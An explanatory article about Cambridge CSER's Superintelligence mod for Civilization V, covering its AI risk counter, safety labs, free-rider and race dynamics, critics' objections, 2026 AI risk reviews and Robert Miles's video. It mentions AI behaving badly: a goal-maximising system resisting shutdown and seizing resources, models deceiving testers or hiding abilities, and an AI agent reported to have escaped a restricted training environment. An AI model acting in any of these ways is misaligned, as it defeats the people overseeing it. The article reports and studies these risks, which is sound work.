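# The Superintelligence mod for Civilization V and Robert Miles's video about it

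## What is the Superintelligence mod, and why did a research centre make it?

The Superintelligence mod is a free modification of *Sid Meier's Civilization V*, a 2010 strategy game by the studio Firaxis. A mod is a change to a published game, made by someone other than its developer, that players can install. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, released this one in January 2018. It adds artificial intelligence as a technology that civilizations can develop. A player can win by building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. But AI research also raises a worldwide risk counter, and if the counter reaches its limit, a superintelligence escapes control and every player loses at once.

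Shahar Avin, a researcher at the centre, managed the project, and the developer Shai Shapira made the mod, according to CSER's announcement. They released it on the Steam Workshop, where players on the online game shop Steam share mods, in two versions: one for the base game and one for Brave New World, a 2013 expansion that reworked trade, culture and diplomacy. They presumably needed two versions because an expansion changes the rules a mod builds on. The January date comes from the introduction to Rock, Paper, Shotgun's interview with Avin, *The creator of the Civilization V superintelligence mod on AI safety* (2018). Avin gives the year as 2017 in a later book chapter, *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024), perhaps counting from a version that existed before the public launch.

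CSER studies risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilization, including engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and AI. The philosopher Huw Price, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees founded it in 2012. It is now one of three research centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. Sonja Amadae directs it, and Avin still works there as an assistant research professor.

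### Civilization V

Each player leads one historical civilization, such as Rome or India, from a single city in 4000 BC to the near future. Other people or, more often, the game's own program control the other civilizations. Players commonly call the computer-controlled civilizations "the AI", but the AI in the mod's story is a technology that any civilization can pursue.

On each turn, a player moves armies and settlers around a map, decides what each city will build next, and chooses a technology for the civilization to research. Cities get food, gold, building capacity and science from the land around them and from their buildings; a library, for instance, adds science. A city can build only one thing at a time, so it can't build an army while it is building a university. Most of the game's difficulty comes from this constraint, and the mod depends on it too, since players must divide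 the same cities and gold between research into safe AI and everything else they want.

Players research technologies in a fixed order, called the technology tree. A civilization needs pottery before it can research writing, and writing before it can build a library. It takes hundreds of turns to reach the technologies of the twentieth and twenty-first centuries at the end of the tree. The mod's additions are also there, so its makers suggest starting a game in the modern era, as PC Gamer's *University of Cambridge launches Civ 5 superintelligence mod* reported.

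Two other features of the ordinary game, city-states and wonders, matter for the mod. City-states are small nations of one city each that never compete to win but support whichever civilization courts them with gold or favours. Wonders are great constructions, such as the Pyramids. Only one of each can exist in the world, so once a civilization finishes one and gains its benefits, its rivals can no longer build it.

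In an article introducing the mod in the Italian newspaper *La Repubblica*, Iannaccone (2018) listed three traditional ways to win the game, which are to launch a spaceship to Alpha Centauri, conquer every other civilization's capital, or become head of the United Nations. Players of Civilization V can also win through culture, and if nobody has won by 2050, the player with the highest score wins. The spaceship is the science victory, which a player earns by reaching the end of the technology tree and building what it unlocks. The mod replaces the spaceship with a safe superintelligence.

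That swap changes how the game can end. Under Civilization V's ordinary rules, somebody always wins. If a player neglects science, for example, a rival may win by launching a spaceship. The mod adds an ending in which all the civilizations lose together.

### The ideas the mod borrows

In a 1965 paper, the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, speculated about an "ultra-intelligent machine". The University of Cambridge's article on the proposal to found CSER begins with that paper. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work would also be better at designing machines. Its successors would be better still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the machine the last invention that people would need to make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defined a superintelligence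 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. LessWrong's *Superintelligence* quotes this definition, which most writers on the subject use.

AI safety research aims to ensure that AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. Much of it deals with the alignment problem, which is how to give a system goals that match those of the people it is supposed to serve. The worry is that a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would pursue that goal very effectively. Rock, Paper, Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod*, a review of the mod that also introduces some AI theory, cites the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, for the point that the danger comes from competence rather than malevolence.

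The orthogonality thesis, as Avin formulates it, is the argument that arbitrarily high intelligence is compatible with a wide range of ultimate goals, including some that would strike people as foolish. Avin's example is *Universal Paperclips*, a 2017 browser game by the designer Frank Lantz, in which the player is an AI whose only purpose is to make paperclips. The AI gets better at strategy, finance and engineering, and it keeps making paperclips. The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't show how likely a real developer is to end up with such a machine, but it is a reason not to count on intelligence to correct a wrong goal.

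Bostrom developed the idea of instrumental convergence, which holds that certain intermediate goals are useful to a system whatever its final goal, so systems with very different purposes would tend towards the same behaviour. The review explains this with an example from Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California. Someone tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron with water. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. It can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, so it maximises the probability.

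After a few buckets that probability is perhaps 99.9 per cent. A human servant would stop there, but the broom can still gain up to a tenth of a per cent by checking the level again or adding more water in case of a leak. Using up time, material or other people's property doesn't lower the score, so any action that raises the probability at all is worth taking. More intelligence would help the broom find such actions, and one way to get it is to turn whatever is at hand into computer chips. The broom also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because that would threaten the whole score.

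The argument barely depends on the goal being to fill a cauldron. A system told to make paperclips or cure cancer would have much the same reasons to acquire extra resources and stop anyone from switching it off. But the form of the goal matters a good deal. The conclusion would be weaker if the broom's score fell with every bucket it used, or if the broom could settle for 99 per cent. Part of safety research is trying to specify such goals in a way that holds up in a very capable system.

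Price gave a less technical version when the three founders proposed CSER. Gorillas are dying out, Price said, because people control the environment in ways that suit people, even though people aren't particularly hostile to gorillas. On this view, a rogue superintelligence is dangerous to everyone, including whoever built it. In the mod, the civilization whose laboratories did most of the research is defeated along with everyone else.

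### What Avin wanted the mod to do

Avin explained the mod's purpose in CSER's announcement, in interviews and in a talk. His explanations overlap, but they contain four separate aims, and the mod could achieve some without achieving others.

The most public aim was to take "serious issues to a wider audience", as Avin told *MIT Technology Review*. In CSER's announcement, Avin said that players should experience the tensions and hard decisions on the way to superintelligent AI. According to a summary of Avin's talk in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Civilization V video game mod superintelligent AI*, the mod aimed to make some of the issues concrete by putting individuals in a situation where both the risks and the possible solutions are within reach. Avin knew that a game about extinction might simply frighten people, but told *MIT Technology Review* that players would also see the tools for reducing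 the risk.

CSER in particular had a reason to care about this. Price had said at the outset that some of these dangers sound like science fiction, and that failing to investigate them seriously for that reason would itself be dangerous. A video game is an odd way to make them seem less like science fiction, but it reaches people who would never open a paper on existential risk.

Avin also wanted to recruit people to AI safety. In The Verge's *An institute studying ‘existential risk’ has made a Civilization mod*, Avin spoke of wanting "to get people with the right skillset interested" and of growing the field of people who care about AI safety. This is a much narrower aim than reaching a wide audience. Five players who went on to work on AI safety would serve it better than a hundred thousand who enjoyed an afternoon with the mod and forgot about it.

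CSER also made the mod for research, to test its own ideas. Avin described this to *MIT Technology Review* as putting the centre's concepts of existential risk from superintelligence into "a restricted yet rich world simulator". Building the mod has some value even before anybody plays it, because a game designer has to be more specific than an essayist who claims that competition between nations makes AI more dangerous. The designer has to decide how much danger each laboratory adds, whether the danger belongs to one nation or to the world, what reduces it, and what players must give up to reduce it.

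Playing the mod then shows how those decisions interact. Avin told *The Verge* about one surprising result, that a civilization stuck between two aggressive neighbours finds AI risk very hard to manage because its resources go into fighting wars. The difficulty came from the combination of Shapira and Avin's rules for AI with Firaxis's rules for war. This is weak evidence about the real world, because it is the impression of a designer who helped to set the game's dangers, and *The Verge* remarked that Civilization V is not a serious research tool. Playing is better understood as a way for designers to notice a consequence of their own assumptions that they could easily miss on paper.

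Finally, Avin wanted to see how players would respond when the decisions about AI were theirs. This requires watching the players or asking them afterwards, since a download from the Steam Workshop does not send back a record of what each player chose and why. Avin tried the mod on a closed group of testers, whose responses were mixed.

This last aim is also in tension with outreach. A teacher would want to explain the danger early and point out the remedy, but that text would influence players' choices, and a researcher who wants to know what people do under competitive pressure should leave them alone.

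### Why Civilization

In CSER's announcement, Avin explained the choice of the Civilization series by saying that the games present complex, interlocking systems in a fun and educational way and had already covered two major risks, nuclear war and global warming.

Both precedents are real, and the treatment of global warming is very close to what CSER built. In the first Civilization, released in 1991, industrial cities polluted the land around them. If players didn't clean up the pollution, the climate warmed and good farmland turned to desert or swamp. Factories benefited the player who owned them, but the damage could fall on others. Civilization V dropped global warming, so a player who knew only that edition would not have met a shared danger of this type. It did keep nuclear weapons, which kill much of a city's population and leave fallout that workers have to clear. Players choose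 to use those weapons against each other, whereas AI risk in the mod, like global warming in the first game, builds up from decisions that each look sensible to the player who makes them.

In the 2024 chapter, Avin distinguishes games about AI that are mainly stories from rich simulators such as the mod and the space strategy game *Stellaris*. In the simulators, AI is one technology among many, so players can explore how it interacts with diplomacy or resource management. This helps explain the choice to modify Civilization V. It already had wars, alliances, trade and a race for technology, which a new game about AI would have had to build from scratch, and its players already understood them.

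Civilization V also had a large audience. It had sold about eight million copies by 2016, and when the mod was released, Gizmodo reported that it regularly had more simultaneous players than its successor, Civilization VI, partly because of its very active modding community. Modders of the series had argued over how the games portray science long before CSER arrived. In *Modding the History of Science*, Owens studied Civilization III modders who were designing a new model of science and technology for the game and debating whether "medicine" ought to include non-Western health practices. These players already treated a technology tree as a claim about how knowledge develops, and felt free to correct it.

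## How does the mod change the game?

The mod leaves most of a Civilization V game unchanged. Players still found cities, trade and fight under Firaxis's rules, and won't notice a difference until they near the end of the technology tree.

### AI research labs and the new science victory

The new technologies include Machine Learning and Orthogonality Thesis, according to Gamepur's *Civilization V Receives ‘Superintelligence’ Technology Mod From University of Cambridge*. They unlock new buildings. The orthogonality thesis is an odd technology because it is a philosophical argument, but the game's ordinary technology tree already includes philosophy and theology.

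One of these buildings is the AI research lab, which produces AI research points. The first civilization to collect enough points builds a safe superintelligence and wins the game. A player could build the old spaceship without endangering anyone else, but AI research labs put every civilization at risk, including those without labs.

The mod also adds a wonder, Deep Blue, named after the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. The Verge reported that the wonder boosts its owner's AI research. Because it is a wonder, players race to build it while also racing to develop superintelligence.

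AI is useful well before anyone wins with it. According to CSER's announcement, AI "initially provides benefits", and Avin writes that a player can use it to gain a strategic advantage. One late technology, militarised AI, gives a civilization an edge in war. A player who plans to win by conquest and has no interest in building a superintelligence may therefore still want some AI, and that player adds to the danger too.

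### The AI risk counter

Every AI research lab, whoever owns it, raises the AI risk counter. According to Rock, Paper, Shotgun's review, developing militarised AI also raises it significantly, and everybody loses when it reaches 800. The game then announces that a rogue superintelligence has appeared somewhere in the world.

Despite its name, the counter measures the total amount of dangerous research done by all civilizations, not a probability. In a blog post quoted in the MetaFilter thread *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* (2018), the games researcher Mike Cook noted that the takeover "will always happen unless players avert it" and isn't a matter of chance. The world ends when the counter reaches 800, but until then it is as safe as it was at zero. Anyone can check the total and work out how many turns are left.

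Avin kept using shared numbers of this kind. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes a later game that groups play in person. Its "world chaos" number represents global instability, including the harm that AI does to people outside the organisation developing it.

In the technology tree, players reach AI research long before the technology for making it safe, so for a while the counter can only go up. During that period, a player can slow the rise only by building fewer AI research labs, and has no such control over rivals' labs.

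### AI safety labs

A player can hold back the counter by building an AI safety lab in any suitable city or by paying city-states to build them. Paying city-states costs gold, but it leaves the player's own cities free for other work and doesn't strengthen a rival.

Accounts differ on what the safety labs do to the counter. According to Rock, Paper, Shotgun's review, they slow its rise. The Verge reported that players can keep the counter "low" by building them, which may mean that the labs slow its rise or that they lower it. According to MIT Technology Review's *A game of Civilization may help people understand AI's existential threat*, only safety research mitigates the risk, which fits either reading.

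Safety labs slow the counter. The review is the best evidence for this, because its writer had played the mod and was describing a rule rather than summarising an interview. It is unclear what happens when there are enough safety labs to outweigh the research labs. Avin told The Verge that players need "more safe AI research than rogue AI research", which suggests that the two offset each other and that enough safety labs would at least stop the counter, and might make it fall.

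How people should play depends on whether the counter can fall or only stop rising. If it can fall, a player can build research labs as fast as possible, let the counter climb to 700, and lower it afterwards. If it can only stop, every point is permanent, and restraint matters most early on, before anyone can build a safety lab.

### A worked example

The reviews give the limit of 800 but not what a lab costs or how many points it adds each turn. The rates below are invented to show how the rules interact.

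Suppose five civilizations have two AI research labs each, and every lab adds 1 point to the counter per turn. The counter fills at 800 points, so the ten labs fill it in 80 turns. If one civilization builds safety labs that cancel 4 points a turn, the counter rises by 6 a turn and takes 134 turns to fill. That is a delay of 54 turns, which is a lot in a game that lasts 500 turns at standard speed.

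All five civilizations get the 54 turns, though only one contributed. Economists call something like this a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they helped provide it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Clean air is the usual example. Public goods tend to be scarce because everyone would rather somebody else provided them.

The race makes this worse. Someone who pays for cleaner air loses money, but the neighbours don't use the clean air to beat them at anything. In the mod, a civilization that builds safety labs gives its rivals time to win. Suppose a civilization with two research labs needs 100 turns to collect enough AI research points to win, and building the safety labs delays it by 10 turns. If nobody builds safety labs, the counter fills and everyone loses on turn 80. If one civilization builds them all, it would finish on turn 110, but one of its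 rivals will win on turn 100. The game treats this defeat the same as if the civilization had let the counter fill.

Avin had this in mind when he told The Verge that investment in AI safety is "in some sense altruistic" and that the mod tries to replicate that. The investment is only partly altruistic, because the civilization that makes it also escapes the rogue superintelligence and can still win. For a civilization that is far enough ahead, investing in safety is simply the best way to win, so the dilemma arises only between close competitors. If the rivals in the example needed 150 turns instead of 100, the civilization investing in safety would finish on turn 110, long before any of them and with 24 turns left on the counter. Rock, Paper, Shotgun's reviewer was in roughly this position. With technology far beyond the neighbours', the reviewer felt no pressure to build an unsafe number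 of research labs and could wait for safety labs to become available.

When the competitors are close, they could share the cost. Suppose that each of the five cancels 0.8 of a point per turn and falls behind by 2 turns. Together they cancel the same 4 points, everyone is on course to finish on turn 102, and the race is as even as it was before. But each civilization would do better still if it left the paying to the others, provided that enough of them pay:

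| Civilizations that pay | Points cancelled per turn | Turn on which the counter fills | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 134 | An even race to turn 102 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 118 | The one that didn't pay wins on turn 100 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 106 | One of the two that didn't pay wins on turn 100 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 96 | Everyone loses |
| 1 | 0.8 | 87 | Everyone loses |
| 0 | 0 | 80 | Everyone loses |

On these numbers, two civilizations can free-ride, but if three do, the counter fills 4 turns before anybody can win. Every civilization would like to be one of the two. A player with human rivals can argue with them about who should contribute. Against computer-controlled civilizations, the player depends on which buildings the game's program chooses, and may have to make the whole contribution alone.

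### Racing to finish first

A player could also try to avoid the problem by researching faster. Suppose one civilization in the example doubles its research labs from two to four, and this halves the time it needs from 100 turns to 50. The world's labs, now twelve in total, add 600 points in those 50 turns. This is well short of the limit, so the civilization wins without building any safety labs.

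Its rivals can work this out too. If all five civilizations double their labs, the twenty labs fill the counter in 40 turns, when everyone is still 10 turns away from winning. Doubling again doesn't help, because forty labs fill the counter in 20 turns and each civilization needs 25 to win.

A civilization needs 200 turns of lab work to win, such as two labs running for 100 turns or eight running for 25, and each turn of lab work adds 1 point of risk. If five civilizations keep pace with each other and build no safety labs, they will have added 1,000 points by the time any of them can finish, which is over the limit of 800. Such a race ends in defeat at any speed, yet each civilization can improve its own chances by speeding up.

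Safety labs, by contrast, cancel risk every turn, so the same labs give more protection in a slower race. Labs that cancel 4 points a turn remove 400 points of risk over 100 turns, but only 100 over 25. The mod's real rates may differ from these, but this part of the argument depends only on research labs adding risk in proportion to the progress they make and safety labs canceling a fixed amount each turn.

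### War

Avin's observation about the player stuck between two aggressive neighbours follows from the same rules, because an army uses the cities and gold that safety labs need.

Suppose that the one civilization willing to build safety labs spends the first 40 turns of the example fighting. The counter rises by 10 a turn and stands at 400 when the labs open. The other 400 points take another 67 turns at 6 a turn, so the counter fills on turn 107 instead of turn 134. Every civilization loses 27 turns, half of what the safety labs would have added, including those on the far side of the map that had nothing to do with the war.

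War also makes militarised AI more attractive. Rock, Paper, Shotgun's reviewer ignored it because he was too far ahead to need it, but a player about to lose a city would find it much harder to refuse. The counter would then rise because there would be fewer safety labs to hold it back and a dangerous new technology pushing it up. An aggressor can cause this without having any AI of its own.

Avin compared the situation to climate change, telling The Verge that such problems need "altruism and strong international cooperation". As in the mod, countries that cut their emissions pay for a benefit that everyone shares. But the mod also rewards whoever develops superintelligence first, which makes cooperation harder.

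### Did the released mod have AI treaties?

The obvious solution is an agreement, and the mod may once have had a rule for it. Civic Tech Field Guide's summary of Avin's talk lists negotiating "AI treaties with other civilizations" among the things players can do. But neither CSER's announcement nor Avin's later description of the mod mentions treaties, and neither does Rock, Paper, Shotgun's review. The talk also covered the version that a closed group of testers played, so the treaties may have belonged to that version and been removed before the release. They may also have survived as a minor feature that reviewers didn't think worth describing.

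The lack of treaties matters because a treaty could move the players in the example to the top row of the table, where all five build safety labs and nobody falls behind. The treaty would need a way for players to check that the others were building their safety labs, and a penalty for those who weren't. Without treaties, a player has only the ordinary tools of Civilization V for dealing with a rival who builds research labs but no safety labs. For example, the player can bribe the rival, if the rival will accept, or invade and capture the cities that have the labs, which leaves fewer resources for safety labs at home.

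## Does the mod represent AI risk fairly?

Within weeks of the mod's release, two people criticized its picture of AI risk for opposite reasons. Rock, Paper, Shotgun's reviewer, who considers superintelligent AI one of the greatest risks to humanity, thought the mod made too weak a case for taking that risk seriously. The games researcher Mike Cook thought the mod presented a possible danger as a certain one, with Cambridge's name attached.

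### Late safety research and a race with one winner

Rock, Paper, Shotgun's reviewer praised the mod for making AI research possible long before safety research, because AI safety advocates often warn of the same gap in the real world. The warning is plausible, but the mod's technology tree makes the gap unavoidable, whereas real researchers can start on safety whenever they like. Bostrom, for example, published a book about superintelligence and how to control it in 2014, when nobody knew how to build one. The reviewer thinks the best argument for safety research is that nobody knows how much time is left, so people should begin as early as possible.

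The reviewer also thought the mod was right to let the first civilization to build a superintelligence take everything. In reality this would happen only if the first superintelligence improved so quickly that no rival could catch up, as in Good's intelligence explosion. If a rival could build its own a few months later, coming first would matter much less. The mod also inherited this rule from Civilization V, where any victory, including the spaceship victory that the mod replaces, ends the game for everyone else.

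### The visible limit

The reviewer's main complaint was that players know exactly when AI will take over. The reviewer thought much of the real danger comes from not knowing this, but admitted that a long game that ended suddenly at an unpredictable point wouldn't be much fun, and asked only that the mod acknowledge the inaccuracy.

A designer could keep some of the uncertainty without catching players off guard by having the game pick the limit at random at the start, anywhere from 400 to 1,200, and telling players only the range. A player who wins with the counter at 790 was never in danger under the mod's actual limit of 800, but would have had a 49 per cent chance of losing before reaching 790 under the random one. Bringing the counter down to 500 would cut that chance to 12.5 per cent, so safety labs would be worth building even for a player who never expected to get near 800.

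Uncertainty would also make it harder for rivals to hold back. In the earlier example, if three of the five civilizations pay for safety labs, they lose to one of the two that don't. But none of the three would gain by also refusing to pay, because the counter would then fill before anyone could win.

With the random limit, a civilization that refuses to pay has a 15 per cent chance of winning, whereas one that pays has none. The counter would stand at 840 on turn 100, and there is a 45 per cent chance that the limit is higher. If it is, the civilization would be in an even race with the two others that didn't pay. A visible limit removes this temptation, so the mod probably understates how hard it would be for real rivals to restrain themselves.

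### An easy lead and a hidden encyclopedia

The reviewer called the late game, where all the mod's additions are, by far the weakest part of Civilization. Once a player pulls ahead, as the reviewer did, the rest of the game is usually a formality. Gizmodo also thought the end of a Civilization game could be a chore, but suggested that for that reason the mod might improve it.

The reviewer blamed the difficulty setting for much of the easy lead, finding "Prince", the regular setting, a little too easy and the next one up far too hard. The reviewer thought that in a closer game, it would have been interesting to decide whether to accept a greater risk of catastrophe for an advantage. Starting in the modern era, as the mod's makers advise, should also help because it gives a player less time to build a lead.

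An easy win can be realistic, since a real developer far ahead of everyone else would also have less reason to cut corners. But a player who is never in a close race may conclude that AI risk is easy to manage.

Players could also miss the reasons for worrying about AI. Short quotations appear when a player researches the new technologies, but the fuller explanations are in the Civilopedia, an in-game encyclopedia that players don't have to open. The reviewer discovered these entries only after finishing the game, and feared that most people would miss them. The reviewer would have replaced the game's science adviser with an AI adviser who explained the arguments when they became relevant. Without an explanation, a player sees a number rise and the world end, and might dismiss the idea as science fiction, which is the reaction CSER was trying to overcome.

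### Is catastrophe too certain?

In the blog post "Scientific Victory" (January 2018), Cook disputed Avin's statement in CSER's announcement that games are "an excellent way to deliver a complex message", arguing that they aren't always. According to the extract in *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics*, the MetaFilter thread about the post, Cook read the certainty of the takeover as a message that AI is fundamentally unsafe and that any experiment with it will destroy civilization.

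The second half of Cook's claim goes too far. Players can build research labs, benefit from AI for many turns and win with a safe superintelligence, so plenty of experiments end well. But Cook is right that the mod treats disaster as the default. Bostrom's book has a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?", and the reviewer noted that even Bostrom hesitates to give a firm yes, although the book's arguments lead toward that answer. The reviewer didn't think the mod exaggerated the threat, but acknowledged that this view is far from a scientific consensus.

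A less likely catastrophe would have been hard to show in the mod, because a full game of Civilization takes many hours and most people will play the mod only a few times. If ignoring safety led to disaster in 5 per cent of games, 86 per cent of players who ignored safety in three games would never see a disaster, and they might decide that safety labs were a waste of gold. A commenter in the MetaFilter thread raised this problem, noting that nobody is going to play a game 10,000 times. The commenter had never seen the AI rebellion in *Stellaris*, despite guessing that it happened in about one game in five, and also thought that merely talking about a very rare event leads people to overestimate its likelihood.

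A guaranteed disaster is therefore a reasonable way to make players deal with the problem, as long as nobody takes it as an estimate of how likely the disaster is. The random limit described above would make the disaster a little less certain, since a careless player would sometimes avoid it.

Avin's reply to MIT Technology Review about fear was that players also see the tools for reducing the risk. That is a good answer to the charge that the mod leaves people feeling helpless, but it doesn't answer Cook's objection that the mod makes the danger look too certain. Cook may be right, but the mod also makes the solution look much easier than it is, because its safety labs always work. In reality, a research group can spend years on a method that turns out to be useless, or that works on today's systems and fails on more capable ones.

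### Slavery, authority and branding

Cook also objected that the mod advocates making technology the "slave" of mankind. Some MetaFilter commenters agreed, and one suggested that giving AI civil rights would help prevent it from harming people. Another replied that an AI is not a person and so can't be enslaved.

The objection is strongest against a safety method that restrains a machine with wishes of its own. Much of alignment research tries instead to give the machine the right goals, so that it doesn't need restraining. The mod doesn't distinguish between the two, since a safety lab just holds back the counter. Whether a real AI could have interests that matter is an open question, and the mod gives players no way to explore it. *Stellaris* does raise the question. According to one commenter, its machine uprising can start when an empire relies heavily on robots without giving them citizenship,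 and the rebels may spare empires that treated their own robots well.

Cook's complaint about authority is harder to answer. Cook wrote that the mod might not have been a problem if a hobbyist had made it, but CSER's and Cambridge's names gave it the weight of academic endorsement. A player may reasonably assume that researchers who study extinction chose each rule because it is true. Some rules, such as the delay before safety research, do reflect what the researchers believe, but others are there because Civilization works that way or because the alternative would be tedious, and players can't tell which is which. CSER could have fixed this easily by listing the main simplifications on the mod's download page. The reviewer, who was much more worried about AI than Cook seems to have been, wanted a similar acknowledgement about the visible limit.

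Cook also wrote that the mod felt "more like a branding activity for the lab", and assumed that CSER had modelled the safety labs on itself. The reviewer accepted that CSER stood to gain from exaggerating the threat, at least until people trusted it less as a result. The rules do present CSER favourably, because the main remedy for AI risk is to fund more institutions like it. The Verge also noted that experts are divided over the threat and that the mod leaves out more immediate risks from AI.

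But the publicity doesn't show whether CSER believes in the danger or merely profits from talking about it, since either kind of organisation would want publicity. Avin's stated research aims count a little against the charge of pure branding, as does his remark, reported by Gizmodo, that playing the mod made him think harder about the dangers of AI. However, both come from the person with the most interest in defending the project. The charge also has no bearing on whether the mod is accurate, since CSER could have made an accurate mod for publicity or a misleading one in good faith.

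### Does the technology tree make AI look inevitable?

Slocombe's *Playing Games with Technology* examines the technology trees of six Civilization games and the assumptions behind them. Every technology on the tree can be discovered, and no research leads to a dead end. A civilization can never lose a technology it has. The tree never changes during a game, and players can use technologies only in ways the designers planned.

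These assumptions make history look more orderly than it was. In Civilization V, a civilization must discover refrigeration before penicillin. Slocombe quotes MacNeil, who also studied the series, as saying that requiring atomic theory before ecology makes the actual order of events feel "necessary and unavoidable". A MetaFilter commenter traced the idea of a fixed order to the nineteenth century, when Europeans ranked societies on a single ladder of progress. The commenter was disappointed that Cambridge had used Civilization at all.

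The mod drops one of these assumptions. Slocombe points out that research in the Civilization games carries no risk, and in the mod it does. But the mod keeps the other assumptions and applies them to future discoveries, which can't be checked against history. A designer who puts penicillin on the technology tree knows that somebody discovered it. Nobody knows whether a safe superintelligence is possible, or whether it would take ten years or two hundred, but in the mod any civilization with enough AI research points gets one. The mod also makes Orthogonality Thesis a technology, so a player who researches it always finds that it holds, even though real philosophers could still reject it.

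Players can ignore the AI technologies and try to win by conquest or culture, but the only way to stop a rival from pursuing them is to conquer that rival. AI therefore looks inevitable partly because the technology tree guarantees that it will work, and partly because any rival can build it. The guarantee is just a convention of the game, but the point about rivals is a serious argument about the real world, and people who want to slow AI development have to answer it.

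It isn't clear how much of this players absorb. Slocombe cites another critic, Carr, who objects that it is nonsensical to criticise a simulation for being reductive, and that finding a bias in a game doesn't show that it affects anyone's attitudes. Slocombe replies that teachers who use such games still need to question their assumptions. That applies to CSER too, since it released the mod partly to educate people.

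### Can anyone read the risk counter in 2026?

Every player in the mod can look up the risk to the whole world. The closest equivalents in 2026 are the reports in which AI companies assess the dangers of their own models. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concluded in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low.

METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, reviewed this conclusion in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to do much harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident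 that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

In the mod's terms, this is like seeing 200 on the counter without being sure that it would show 600 if the true figure were 600. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

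A second review, with much more access to Anthropic's data, dealt with AI that speeds up AI research, the process that drives Good's intelligence explosion. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Almost four months later, experts with privileged access still couldn't say for certain whether the models had crossed it, whereas a player of the mod could have checked immediately.

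Anthropic lists some reasons for this uncertainty among the limitations of its report. Models might have hidden abilities, or might recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities might change suddenly as they get larger. In the mod, by contrast, the counter rises steadily and no AI can hide from it. The counter also adds up the danger from every civilization, whereas a company's report covers only that company's models. The evidence from 2026 strongly supports the reviewer's complaint. It also suggests that, outside the game, nobody can reliably measure the danger or knows how much is too much.

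### Can rivals agree to hold back?

The mod represents competition more fairly. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argued that companies needed shared rules so that cautious ones wouldn't fall behind. It said it had paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

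Here OpenAI, one of the competitors, describes the mod's dilemma. It has an interest in presenting its pause as a sacrifice, but the proposal would make little sense if caution had no disadvantages.

The companies would also need a number to base the limits on. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A model that always had to guess among ten equally likely words would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower score.

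Perplexity is closer to the mod's AI research points than to its risk counter, because it measures how capable a model is but doesn't directly measure how dangerous it is. In the mod the difference hardly matters, since each research lab adds to both totals. Two real models could predict text equally well and behave very differently, for example if one had learned to deceive the people testing it. Altman and Brockman partly allowed for this by proposing that the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

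They didn't say where that limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. A treaty in the mod would have to settle the same questions, and without answers to them each company has the same reason to cheat as the civilizations in the example. But the mod's civilizations have no authority above them, whereas many of the real rivals are companies, and a government can impose a limit on the companies in its own country. It would still have to worry about companies elsewhere. Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards.

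The mod also leaves out a reason for wanting competition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that competition gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. The argument may be self-serving, since OpenAI is in the race, but it raises the question of how the winner would treat everybody else. Players never find out, because the game ends as soon as one civilization has a safe superintelligence.

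## What did Robert Miles's video do, and did the project work as outreach?

Robert Miles explains AI safety research on YouTube. His video "Superintelligence Mod for Civilization V" introduced CSER's mod to people who might never install it. *CiV 5 Best Ai Mods*, a list of recommended mods on Gamers Decide, gives the video's title under the words "See Superintelligence in action". No transcript or detailed written account of the video has been found, so its date, its length, how the game in it went and what Miles thought of the mod are unconfirmed.

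Miles's views on explaining AI safety by video are much better documented. His channel, Rob Miles AI, is described on Upcarta, a directory of online content, as putting "aside the science fiction" and offering videos about AI safety research "for everyone". Miles has also helped research organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, communicate their work.

### Why explain AI safety on YouTube?

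In Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Miles argued that people often credit an idea to a book when they got it from a blog post or a video about the book, because the book sounds more impressive. Anyone who judges influence by what people say they have read will therefore underrate videos. Miles thinks this leaves YouTube neglected, and that people who explain research there have to accept some loss of status. By the same reasoning, researchers probably neglect video games even more. This is a reason to try a mod, but it doesn't show that mods work, since a neglected medium can still be a bad one.

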